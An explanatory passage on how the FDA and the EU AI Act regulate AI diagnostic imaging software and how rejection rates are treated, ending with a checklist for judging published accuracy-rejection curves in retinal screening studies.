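The FDA's rules for retinal diagnostic software, which it created when it authorised IDx-DR, are more specific. Manufacturers must train users to take good photographs, test whether the training works, and report performance for each output with confidence intervals. The FDA published broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025 and has put it on a priority list of documents it intends to finalise. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

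The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk. Manufacturers must state the software's accuracy and the circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The people overseeing the software must be able to disregard or override its output. These duties were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027. The Act does not require a system to abstain when its confidence is low.

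None of these guidelines or rules sets an acceptable rejection rate. The closest is the 80% target for IDx-DR, which a manufacturer set for one product and one camera. A hospital therefore has to justify its own limit based on its reading capacity and the harm a delayed diagnosis would cause.

### What to look for in a published curve

- **The starting point.** Check whether the researchers removed poor images before drawing the curve. If they did, "0% rejected" already leaves out some patients.
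- **The operating point.** Look for one marked threshold and a statement of when the researchers chose it and on which data.
- **The number of cases.** Find how many patients and errors remain at that threshold, and how wide the interval is.
- **The third row.** Look for the number of rejected patients with and without the disease. If it is missing, try to work it out from the totals.
- **The unit.** Check whether the rejection rate counts images, eyes, patients or attempts, and how many retakes the study allowed.
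- **The comparison.** A reader's accuracy on all images is not comparable with a model's accuracy on the images it accepted.
- **The follow-up.** Look for the readers' accuracy on the rejected images and the share of referred patients who received a diagnosis.
- **The groups.** Look for rejection and error rates by site, camera and patient group at the marked threshold.
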